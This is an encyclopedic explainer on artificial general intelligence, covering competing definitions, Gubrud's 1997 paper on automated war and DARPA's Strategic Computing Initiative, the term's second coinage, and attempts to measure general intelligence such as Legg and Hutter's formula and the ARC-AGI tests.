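# Artificial general intelligence: what the term means, how the AI industry uses it, and what its critics say

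## What artificial general intelligence is taken to mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine whose intelligence is about as broad as a human's. Researchers have never agreed on a more exact definition. The phrase first appeared in 1997, in a paper by Mark Gubrud on military technology, and a few computer scientists came up with it independently some years later. Building AGI has since become the declared goal of leading AI companies. In September 2026 one of them, OpenAI, announced that AGI might have arrived, or be about to arrive, with its new model Astra, though whether it has depends a good deal on how one defines AGI.

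### Narrow, general and superhuman machines

Narrow AI is a system built for one kind of task, such as playing chess or reading medical scans. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the term "AGI" caught on among colleagues who felt such projects were narrowing their field. The larger ambition of building real thinking machines had fallen into some disrepute by then. Ben Goertzel, who helped spread the new term, told the journalist George Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that anyone who talked about building them in the 1990s was considered "a nutcase".

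A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Goertzel and the other pioneers expected AGI to lead to superintelligence, since they saw nothing special about the human level of intelligence, but they distinguished between the two terms. Many people no longer make this distinction. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that people who say "AGI" today often mean superintelligence or a conscious machine.

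Two older terms overlap in meaning with AGI. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the thesis that a computer running the right program literally understands things. In that sense, a machine could match people at every task and still not be strong AI. Engineers have used the term more loosely. In 2005 Nils Nilsson used "strong AI" or "human-level artificial intelligence" for systems able to do the work people get paid for, as Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. "Human-level AI" is the nearest synonym of AGI, and many writers use the two interchangeably. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) objects that there are tasks no person can do, so a machine confined to human abilities would be human-level without being fully general.

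### Breadth and level

A machine's breadth (how many kinds of things it can do) is separate from its level (how well it does them). A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but useless for anything else. The first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text, the technology behind today's chatbots) could attempt almost any subject but handled most of them poorly.

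The best-known scheme for keeping the two apart comes from the company Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rated systems by performance, meaning how their ability at a task compares with people's, and by generality, meaning the range of tasks over which they reach a given performance. These are their levels, with some of the examples they chose:

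| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems (as of September 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
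| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None (this would be superintelligence) |

"Levels of AGI" treats its "competent" row as the best match for many earlier definitions of AGI, though it finds that OpenAI's, which is based on replacing human labour, fits the "exceptional" row better. It classes the calculator as "Narrow Non-AI" because, although a calculator illustrates the difference between breadth and level, few people would call it artificial intelligence.

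Some disagreements about whether AGI exists are about these two dimensions. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, because language models could discuss a wide range of topics, work in several languages and do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Morris and colleagues accepted that the models had breadth, but replied that a model that writes code or does mathematics unreliably does not yet perform well enough to count as AGI.

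Morris and colleagues, however, divide breadth crudely into only two categories, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, proposed five degrees, ending with a system that can carry out the entire range of human cognitive tasks. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected that Morris and colleagues had made generality an either-or property. The objection seems fair, since a program that handles a dozen office tasks is broader than a chess engine but less general than a person.

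### Four families of definition

The oldest and most popular approach measures machines against human mental abilities. Goertzel and Shane Legg, who suggested the term to him, described AGI as a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. More recent versions list the abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a machine to match a "well-educated adult" in ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and visual processing. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists a different ten, including attention and social cognition.

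A second group of definitions is based on work. OpenAI's founding charter refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Surveys of experts often use the term "high-level machine intelligence", which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains as the ability to practise most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Under these definitions, it doesn't matter how the machine does the job or whether it has mental abilities that nobody pays for.

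The researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", meaning how quickly a system becomes good at tasks it was not prepared for, given its prior knowledge and practice. Under this definition, a system with many skills would score badly if it learned new ones slowly. Chollet considers skill at a task little evidence of intelligence because a developer can produce it with enough data or built-in knowledge.

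The most abstract definition doesn't refer to human beings. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". By "wide" they mean every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. They called this intelligence "universal" because they thought human intelligence was far too limited to be the standard.

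A hypothetical example shows how much these families of definitions differ. Suppose an office system drafts contracts, keeps accounts, writes software and answers customers, around the clock and unsupervised, better than the people who now hold those jobs. If such jobs make up most of the work an economy pays for, the system is AGI on the economic definition. But its makers stopped training it on the day they released it. By Tuesday it has forgotten what a user explained on Monday, and when the government introduces a new tax form, the makers have to retrain it on thousands of completed copies. It falls short of Hendrycks and colleagues' standard, because storing new long-term memories is one of their ten abilities. It does very badly by Chollet's standard, because a human trainee would learn the form from a few examples. Legg and Hutter's measure gives a score rather than a pass or fail,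 and every environment unlike an office would lower this system's score.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, applied a similar comparison to the claim, common between 2023 and 2025, that language models are AGI because they outdo a well-educated adult at many individual mental tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only if good performance on a chosen set of tasks is sufficient. It failed under the human-abilities and efficient-learning definitions, and it could not be judged under the economic definition without data on how far machines could replace workers. One person did all the scoring, and the models have improved since. A capable enough machine would satisfy all three definitions, so the choice between them matters most for machines that are strong in some respects and weak in others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting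 and Scenario Analysis* attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to such differences in definition.

### What the definitions disagree about

Definitions within the same family also differ, first on whether AGI needs a body. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, proposed a test that requires one, in which a machine goes into an average American home and makes coffee. Morris and colleagues treat physical skill as adding to a system's generality but not as a condition of AGI, and Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind alone. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) go further in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal *Nature* that answers yes. They call the demand for a body a prejudice that people apply only to machines, and point out that Stephen Hawking was no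 less intelligent for dealing with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Responding to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the comment by the philosophy site Daily Nous, a reader named Daniel Story noted that Chen and colleagues define AGI as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and that some of those tasks involve moving about. Story's point does not prove that AGI needs a body, but it shows how hard it is to use human beings as the yardstick while setting aside the human abilities that do not fit.

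Writers also disagree about whether AGI requires autonomy, the capacity to act and set goals without prompting. Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin included "autonomous self-control" in their 2007 definition, and OpenAI's charter includes the words "highly autonomous". Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool under full human control to an independent agent, because people may build a very capable machine and still choose not to let it run alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that general intelligence doesn't require autonomy, comparing language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Another reader of Daily Nous, Will Conner, objected that a generally intelligent system should plausibly be able to form new goals when it meets a new situation, which an oracle never has to do.

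Few current definitions require consciousness. Morris and colleagues exclude it because scientists have no agreed way to detect it in a machine. They also exclude any requirement that a machine think or understand as people do, and consider only what the system can accomplish. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing under the Daily Nous report, argues that performance alone cannot define intelligence. A large enough table of stored questions and answers could in principle produce suitable replies to anything a person typed, but nobody would call the table intelligent. If Maudlin is correct, good answers are evidence of intelligence only when one also knows something about how the machine arrived at them. Most people who write definitions of AGI accept this limitation because performance is what they can measure.

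Researchers disagree more sharply about continued learning, which bears directly on current products. The roboticist Murray Shanahan defined AGI by its ability to *learn* as broad a range of tasks as a human, and Morris and colleagues count learning new skills among the prerequisites, because no developer can prepare a system for every use in advance. Chen and colleagues argue that slow learning doesn't count against a machine, since a chess master who needed ten years to reach that standard plays just as well as one who needed a single year. The analogy works for chess, where the task stays the same, but it is weaker for a job whose tasks keep changing, because a machine that learns slowly will often be unable to do the work.

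Definitions also differ on which humans to compare the machine with. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Morris and colleagues count only adults who already have the skill in question, so literate English speakers set the standard for writing English. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar set the highest threshold of the three, an AI that performs all human cognitive skills "better than the smartest humans", in a definition quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). A program that plays chess like an average club member would beat most people in the first group, rank near the middle of the second and lose every game to a grandmaster. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that "human-level" has no fixed meaning, because nobody has settled which tasks to count or how to combine the results.

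In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that these disputes have a common cause. Calling something intelligent partly describes it and partly praises it, so whoever defines AGI also decides which abilities are worth having. A definition that measures success by paid work, for instance, ranks unpaid work lower. On this view, experiments can show whether a machine meets a definition but not which definition to adopt.

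### Terms from the wider argument

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Some researchers believe that AGI or superintelligence would pose one. *Present harms* are harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, surveillance, exploited labour and fraud.

An *autonomous weapon*, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Campaigners call it a killer robot. It does not need general intelligence. A drone that can only find and strike radar transmitters would fit the definition.

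*Industry futurism* here means the accounts of the future that AI companies, their investors and their staff publish to explain or justify their work. For example, the investor Marc Andreessen declares in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that more technology can solve any material problem. Social scientists would call the vision behind such a text an *imaginary*, meaning a shared vision of a future technology that guides what people fund, build and regulate. The term comes from the scholar Sheila Jasanoff. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) apply it to Andreessen's manifesto, to warnings of extinction, and to the programme of researchers who concentrate on present harms. They also cite a study of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, which found that all four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive but made different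 plans in response.

Critics of talk of AGI rely mainly on two arguments. The *distraction argument* is that attention to hypothetical future machines reduces attention to present harms. The *commercial-interest argument* is that talk of AGI persists because it brings AI companies money, power or lighter regulation.

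## The 1997 paper on automated war that first used the term

The American military paid for research on machines with broad, humanlike abilities well before anyone called them AGI. In October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's long-range research agency, published its plan for the Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme to create "machine intelligence" and put it to military use. The programme ran for ten years, cost about a billion dollars and ended without producing intelligent machines. Four years after it ended, Mark Gubrud considered in his paper how war would change if someone built them.

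### The Strategic Computing Initiative

Military computers in the early 1980s could not cope with situations their programmers had not foreseen. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan for the programme, gives the example of a radar that tracked aircraft automatically. In a then-recent conflict, enemy planes approached it in groups of four and scattered in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar kept aiming at the middle of the group until it lost all four. Programmers at home needed several days to correct the fault and send new software to the front. DARPA wanted computers that could see, understand speech, plan and reason, and so adapt to the unexpected.

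DARPA first chose three applications. An autonomous land vehicle would find its own way over roads and open country, the Pilot's Associate would advise the pilot of a combat aircraft, and a battle-management system would help naval commanders assess threats and plan operations. The pilot and the commanders would still make the decisions. But DARPA also suggested that the United States might one day send "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" on reconnaissance and attack missions. It thought that defence against nuclear missiles would probably have to rely almost entirely on automated systems because of how quickly they would need to react.

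The timing helped DARPA get the money. President Reagan was expanding the defence budget, and Congress was worried about Japan's Fifth Generation project, which was also aimed at AI. DARPA estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million. Roland and Shiman's (2002) history of the plan, also titled *Strategic Computing*, gives a total of $1,000,417,775.68 for 1983 to 1993, which Roland obtained through a freedom-of-information request. DARPA commissioned the history but stopped funding it before it was finished, and the two historians never got full access to the agency's records.

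The programme's founders treated an intelligent machine as one engineering problem with several layers. Better chips would allow faster computers, with many processors working in parallel. These computers would run new software for vision, speech and expert judgement, which the military applications would use. But work on the applications began at the same time as the research they depended on, or earlier, so the engineers had to use whatever they could already buy.

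This was a particular problem for the land vehicle. The aerospace company Martin Marietta won the contract in August 1984 and built an eight-wheeled box ten feet high and fourteen feet long. At its first demonstration, in May 1985, the vehicle followed a road near Denver for a kilometre at roughly one metre per second, which DARPA said was a hundred times faster than any autonomous vehicle had driven before. But recognising a road proved much harder than anyone had expected. Shadows, reflected sunlight, dirt on the tarmac and patches of fresh asphalt confused the software. One program worked only on flat ground, and another coped with hills but failed on curves. Martin Marietta's engineers had to prepare for a demonstration once or twice a year, so they preferred safe methods to the riskier ones that university researchers were developing.

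In 1987 the vehicle became the first autonomous vehicle to drive cross-country on a route it had chosen. By that November it averaged 14 kilometres an hour and could steer around plastic dustbins. The army had no requirement for robotic combat vehicles and took little interest. One officer complained that something so huge, slow and white would be an easy target. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988.

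The Pilot's Associate produced some useful components but never became a finished system. Battle management went better, perhaps because the navy wanted it. The developers set up a test room at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor, fed it the same data the headquarters received, and had experienced officers try each version. The navy got two working expert systems, which are programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists. Research on speech recognition met or exceeded its targets. Roland and Shiman also repeat a claim that DART, a program for planning military transport, contributed enough to the Gulf War of 1991 to justify everything the initiative had spent on AI.

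DARPA did not, however, get general-purpose machine intelligence. It had hoped for expert-system software that would serve many different tasks, but by 1986 such systems were clearly hard to use outside the setting they were written for. Researchers also failed to find a single vision method that could handle every kind of road, let alone every landscape. The programme went through at least eight management schemes as its leaders changed. Roland and Shiman attribute the failure mainly to DARPA's attempt to plan how to connect parts that nobody had yet invented. In the late 1980s the agency turned to building faster computers for scientific problems, and the initiative ended almost unnoticed in June 1993.

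People remember the initiative as a failure because they judge it by what DARPA promised in 1983. By other standards it did reasonably well. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) credits the land vehicle with the next major advance in outdoor autonomous driving, and Roland and Shiman think DARPA probably spent the money as effectively as any government research programme. Popular attention still goes to the promise, as in Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s*, whose title refers to the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

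### Gubrud's definition of AGI

Gubrud wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) while he was in the physics department of the University of Maryland. According to his abstract, the paper accompanied a poster for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Most of it is about "assemblers", hypothetical machines that would build things, including copies of themselves, molecule by molecule. A shorter section covers AI.

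Gubrud wrote the paper in response to Pentagon documents in which planners assumed that American technology would dominate the wars of the early twenty-first century. He thought the planners had learned the wrong lesson from the victory over Iraq in 1991. Iraq had no allies to call on, and its weapons were a generation behind. A rival with the same technology as the United States could match its new weapons and attack its weakest points.

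Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples included running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. The systems could be modelled on the brain but didn't have to be. They also didn't need to be "conscious" or have any other ability that their task did not require.

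This defines AGI mainly by the work a machine can do, although it also sets a standard for the machine's speed and complexity. Gubrud wanted to know what would happen when machines could replace people in factories and armies, and for that purpose it didn't matter whether the machines had experiences.

Gubrud thought that merely reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing it. A computer that could reason like a person would also work without rest and have direct access to databases and fast calculation. Its owners could copy it as often as their factories allowed, whereas a human expert takes twenty years to educate. He expected real systems to resemble people only roughly and to develop in unexpected ways, without ever being equivalent to a human.

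### People as the limit on war

Gubrud's main claim about AI was that people, not materials or technology, determine how large a war can be. Even during the Cold War, engineers who thought the enemy was evil got tired, made mistakes and went home to rest. People also resisted being "herded into senseless wars or burdened with futile arms races". Information technology had let each person do more, but it had not replaced people. Stories had long featured robot soldiers, Gubrud wrote, but "a general replacement for the human brain" had always been missing.

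He expected computers to match the brain at the same cost within a few decades. He took this estimate, which was based on the growth of computer power, from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Replacing brains with computers would eventually produce a fully automated system of arms factories and forces, which leaders could order into action "without delay or resistance". The system would still have limits, but he thought they would be far beyond anything in past wars.

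The breadth of Gubrud's definition matters because an automated army that still depended on human miners or mechanics could go no faster than they did, and they could refuse to work. Only machines that could do nearly every job would end that dependence entirely.

The argument covers two kinds of limit, which automation would affect differently. Human fatigue and error restrict how much a country can produce and how quickly its forces can act. A machine removes these limits only if it performs at least as well as the people it replaces. Resistance is a political limit, because a government that needs soldiers has to consider whether they will fight. A ruler with a robot army would not have to fear mutiny, so this part of the argument holds even if the machines fight worse than people.

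The paper assumes that the machines obey. Gubrud mentioned the view that machines more intelligent than humans would inevitably escape human control. He found it even more frightening that they might be committed to warfare and divided between hostile states, because humanity could then die in the crossfire.

### Why Gubrud expected an unstable arms race

Cold War strategists distinguished two kinds of stability. An arms race is stable if neither side can gain much by building faster, because the other will match it, and a crisis is stable if neither side can gain much by moving first. Gubrud argued that a confrontation between countries with self-copying factories would be unstable in both respects.

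His argument about the arms race depends on exponential growth. Assemblers might copy themselves in about fifteen minutes, and each generation a country missed would roughly halve its forces relative to its rival's. At four generations an hour, a country that started one hour late would be outnumbered 16 to 1 (2⁴), so no government could safely wait to see whether a hostile neighbour had begun. The race would slow down only when the competitors began to run out of matter and energy, which might take as little as a few hours.

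Gubrud believed that advanced AI would lead to "essentially the same dilemmas" even if assemblers proved unworkable, because a fully automated industry can in principle build more of itself. He acknowledged that ordinary factories would do so much more slowly, but this weakens his argument more than he allowed. If an automated arms industry doubled in size once a year, a country that started a month late would face a rival with only about 6 per cent more capacity (2^(1/12) ≈ 1.06) and would have time to catch up or negotiate. Such a race could still end in war, but it would resemble the arms races of the twentieth century more than one decided in an afternoon. The slower version is more relevant today because nobody has built an assembler.

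Once the weapons existed, Gubrud expected strong pressure to strike first. Nuclear deterrence had worked partly because submarines could hide in the ocean and retaliate after an attack. Huge numbers of tiny sensors would make hiding them impossible. Opposing fleets of small machines would mix throughout the sea and in orbit, each within immediate reach of its enemies. A side that attacked everywhere at once would gain an advantage, which would grow as the forces became more crowded.

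Nuclear weapons might not prevent this. With deep shelters and cheap interceptors, a government might think it could survive a nuclear attack, and its rivals might respond by building hundreds of thousands or even millions of warheads. Gubrud was less certain about this part. He wrote that so many warheads ought to deter anyone, but he doubted that commanders, "human or otherwise", would stay calm enough for deterrence to work.

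Gubrud thought politics would make matters worse. He expected automation to end wage labour and to reduce world trade, as countries began to make what they needed from local materials. They would then have less reason to keep the peace, just as new machines allowed them to compete over the oceans and space. Governments would also have to judge the threat while weapons were changing quickly and in secret. He pointed out that only thirteen years had passed between the first Soviet atomic bomb and the Cuban missile crisis.

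### From arms control to a ban on autonomous weapons

Gubrud argued that inspectors could check for the most threatening part of a build-up, the sheer mass of weapons, even though a ban on using assemblers to make weapons is easy to dismiss as impossible to verify. He proposed that countries agree to let their treaty partners monitor their territory before a confrontation began, because a race already under way would be much harder to stop.

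He thought the most important new step for the late 1990s was a global treaty against placing or testing weapons in orbit and against targeting objects in space from the ground. He also wanted countries to complete nuclear disarmament and to settle who owned the resources of space and the sea before anyone could exploit them. In the long run he saw no alternative to an "integrated international security system", with common laws on security but local control over other matters. He admitted that this would need unprecedented cooperation and could collapse if countries kept threatening one another. None of these proposals dealt specifically with AI.

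Gubrud later wrote *Stopping Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on a possible autonomous weapons convention, at Princeton University. He argued that America's growing use of drones since 2001 had started a fast-moving robot arms race. Most drones still had remote human operators, but militaries were increasingly interested in making them autonomous. He considered armed robots that select their own targets the most serious issue.

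The following year, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *Stopping killer robots*, Gubrud (2014) argued for a ban on autonomous weapons. He wrote that their supporters were recycling many of the claims that had driven the Cold War. Public opinion was strongly against such weapons, but he believed the major powers would not seriously consider a ban without substantial pressure from civil society. He argued that the traditional law of war already implied strict limits on autonomy, since it fitted well with demands for human control, responsibility and dignity. Payne (2014), in a post on the website Robohub, quoted a passage from the article in which Gubrud observed that in some cases "humans march to orders generated by machines" and asked how people could remain in control of machines with superhuman speed and perhaps superhuman intelligence.

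Gubrud was concerned about human control in both periods of his work. In 1997 he predicted that automation would remove the limits people place on war. A ban on autonomous weapons would preserve one of those limits by requiring a person to decide whom to attack. The case for such a ban doesn't depend on his predictions about assemblers or computers that match the brain, since a fairly simple machine can select a target.

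### The second coinage

In about 2002 a small group of AI researchers arrived at the same phrase while looking for a book title. One of them, Peter Voss, said in an interview with Intel that he was ready to build prototypes when he met a few others who wanted to pursue "the original dream of AI to build thinking machines". They decided to write a book together, and Voss, Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg considered several titles before choosing "artificial general intelligence", with no idea that the term would catch on. *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an IBM explainer (Bergmann and Downie, 2024), credits Legg with the suggestion. Both accounts can be true if Legg proposed the phrase and the others agreed to it.

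The book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, came out in 2007. In the same year, Legg and Marcus Hutter published their mathematical definition of intelligence. A series of AGI conferences began in 2008, giving researchers who wanted to build general systems a place to present their work under that name. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* introduces Goertzel as one of the organisers. The community still exists, and the AGI Society has a conference and a journal. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examines claims about OpenAI's Astra.

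For some years the term was confined, as Musser puts it, to "technical science papers". Even people who used it could be nervous about saying it in public. An article on the website of the petroleum engineers' society SPE describes a talk Demis Hassabis gave in San Francisco in August 2010, in which he began to say he would discuss different approaches to building something, stopped, and then said "AGI". That year he founded DeepMind with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought the company in 2014, so Legg, who had helped choose the book's title, was now pursuing AGI inside one of the world's largest technology companies.

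### Where the industry got the term

The AI industry almost certainly inherited the term from the second coinage. Legg links the book directly to DeepMind, and Goertzel's conferences spread the phrase among other researchers. Gubrud's paper has no comparable connection to any AI company. It was on the web, so someone in Goertzel's circle may have read it and forgotten where the phrase came from. But two people could easily have invented the term separately. Psychologists had been writing about "general intelligence" since the early twentieth century, and anyone who wanted a name for the opposite of narrow AI only had to add "artificial".

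Gubrud's first use of the term therefore does little to explain why companies want to build AGI. He was warning against the automation of war, so his paper doesn't prove that AGI began as a military project. The military did influence the field in other ways. DARPA was trying to build general machine intelligence fourteen years before Gubrud named it. When the attempt failed, researchers went back to treating vision, speech and planning as separate problems, the kind of specialisation that Goertzel's circle disliked.

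OpenAI's charter, like Gubrud's paper, defines AGI by the work it can do. In this respect the industry's later language is closer to Gubrud's than to Goertzel and Legg's, though there is no sign that OpenAI took the idea from him. Both had reason to ask whether a machine can replace a person at work, since OpenAI hopes to sell machine labour and Gubrud, a physicist, was worried about automated armies.

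## Attempts to measure general intelligence in machines

Measuring general intelligence requires deciding which tasks to set and how to combine the results. Since 2007, researchers have made four main proposals, which differ on both points. In each, a seemingly technical choice can change which machine ranks higher or how close a machine seems to AGI.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would apply to any machine, whatever its design. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turned their verbal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

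Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The letter π (pi) stands for the agent, the machine or person being tested. At each step the agent receives an observation and a reward, and π is the rule it uses to choose its next action from everything that has happened so far. The letter μ (mu) stands for an environment, the rule that produces the observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads up, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. The best policy with fair coins is always to guess one, but if the coins are biased, a good player will notice after some rounds and change the guess.

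V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent π can expect to collect in the environment μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments in which this total cannot exceed 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)), halves with every extra bit. Σ (sigma) means multiplying weight by expected reward for every environment a computer could simulate and adding up the products. The sum, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

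There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter could not give them all the same weight. They gave simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests for people also rely on this principle. For example, someone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although a more complicated formula also produces those four numbers and then gives 58.

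Legg and Hutter's measure ranks simple machines in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores low, as does Deep Blue, which gets almost no reward outside chess. A basic program that records which actions have brought rewards would score higher than Deep Blue, because keeping such records helps a little in many environments. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, which always picks the action with the best expected reward across all environments. Legg and Hutter did not know where people would rank, but thought they might not score much higher than some learning programs, since much of the brain specialises in processing sensory information.

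The main objection is that K, the length of the shortest program, depends on the programming language, or "reference machine", used to run it. Suppose there are only two environments. On one reference machine, the first takes 3 bits to describe and the second takes 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Another reference machine swaps the two lengths. Agent A collects a reward of 0.9 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second, while agent B collects 0.5 and 0.9. Agent A therefore has the higher weighted score on the first machine, and agent B has the higher score on the second.

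| Reference machine | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| First environment 3 bits, second 5 bits | 0.9 × 1/8 + 0.2 × 1/32 ≈ 0.119 | 0.5 × 1/8 + 0.9 × 1/32 ≈ 0.091 |
| First environment 5 bits, second 3 bits | 0.9 × 1/32 + 0.2 × 1/8 ≈ 0.053 | 0.5 × 1/32 + 0.9 × 1/8 ≈ 0.128 |

A is more intelligent on the first machine and B on the second, though neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew that this could happen. They pointed out that any reference machine can simulate any other using a translation program, so switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to each description. They expected the effect on highly intelligent agents to be minor as long as everyone used simple reference machines. But each additional bit halves a weight, so a difference of ten bits changes it by a factor of about a thousand.

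Hutter later helped to prove how serious the problem is. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter constructed reference machines that give nearly all the weight to one environment, in which an agent that departs from a chosen policy receives no further reward. With such machines, any policy a computer can follow, however foolish, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, and a version of AIXI designed for a different reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues that requiring a "natural" reference machine, such as one that other machines can imitate with a short program, would still leave somebody to choose those other machines.

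Even with an agreed reference machine, the measure would have problems. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on its results in the simpler ones. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text, too little to describe an office or a hospital. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving simpler environments more weight.

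Finally, K is not computable. No program can find the shortest description of every environment, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Hutter replied that a definition does not have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, though in practice they can check for only some regularities. Similarly, a tester could estimate Υ by generating environments at random and weighting the agent's results by the length of the program that describes each environment. Legg and Veness worked on making the measure practical in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). An estimate avoids having to compute K, but the tester still has to choose a reference machine.

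The formula has survived mainly as an ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses an agent's hypothetical Legg-Hutter score to explain what "progress" in AI means, without trying to calculate it for any real system. That is probably its best use, since the formula defines complete generality precisely but cannot rank two products in a way their makers would have to accept.

### Chollet's definition and the ARC-AGI tests

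Legg and Hutter did not penalise an agent for the resources it uses. They wrote that they "simply do not care" whether it works by a clever method or by looking up answers in an impossibly large table. Chollet, however, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines this efficiency in terms of the system's priors (what it knows before it starts), its experience (the practice it gets) and the difficulty of generalising. Generalisation is harder the more the test differs from the practice. If two systems have the same priors and practise equally, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

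Chollet distinguishes between a system that learns and the programs it produces. A method for training neural networks to play games would be an intelligent system. The finished network that plays one game is a "skill program", a frozen copy of what the system could do at that moment. Most AI tests evaluate the skill program without accounting for how much practice went into it.

Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about the scale, arguing that intelligence always relates to a range of tasks and that researchers can currently assess it meaningfully only over the tasks that matter to people. A fair comparison then requires people and machines to start with the same knowledge. Chollet took his list of that knowledge from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology that people are born with basic assumptions about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and geometry. A test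 should require no other knowledge, so it should not use words, arrows or chess pieces.

His first test of this kind was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Because every puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples, neither memory nor statistics from large amounts of data should help much.

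*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes how AI systems did poorly on the test for about five years and then improved. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that answered straight away did badly even as they grew larger. In 2024 competitors reached 53.5 per cent with test-time training, in which a model adjusts itself to each new puzzle before answering. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they reply, also made large gains. In March 2025 the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, whose rules take several steps to apply. An average puzzle takes a person about five minutes, compared with thirty seconds in the original version. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24 per cent.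 The newsletter writer Alberto reported in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that by July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored above 90 per cent on both versions.

Scores may have risen because the models had become better learners or because they had practised more, and the foundation suspects that practice explains at least part of the rise. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles in the ARC style, check its solutions automatically and train it on the correct ones, millions of times. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model used the right colour for each number in the ARC code, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. ARC material was therefore probably common in its training data. This doesn't show how much of the score came from practice, and under Chollet's definition nobody can infer intelligence from a score without knowing that amount.

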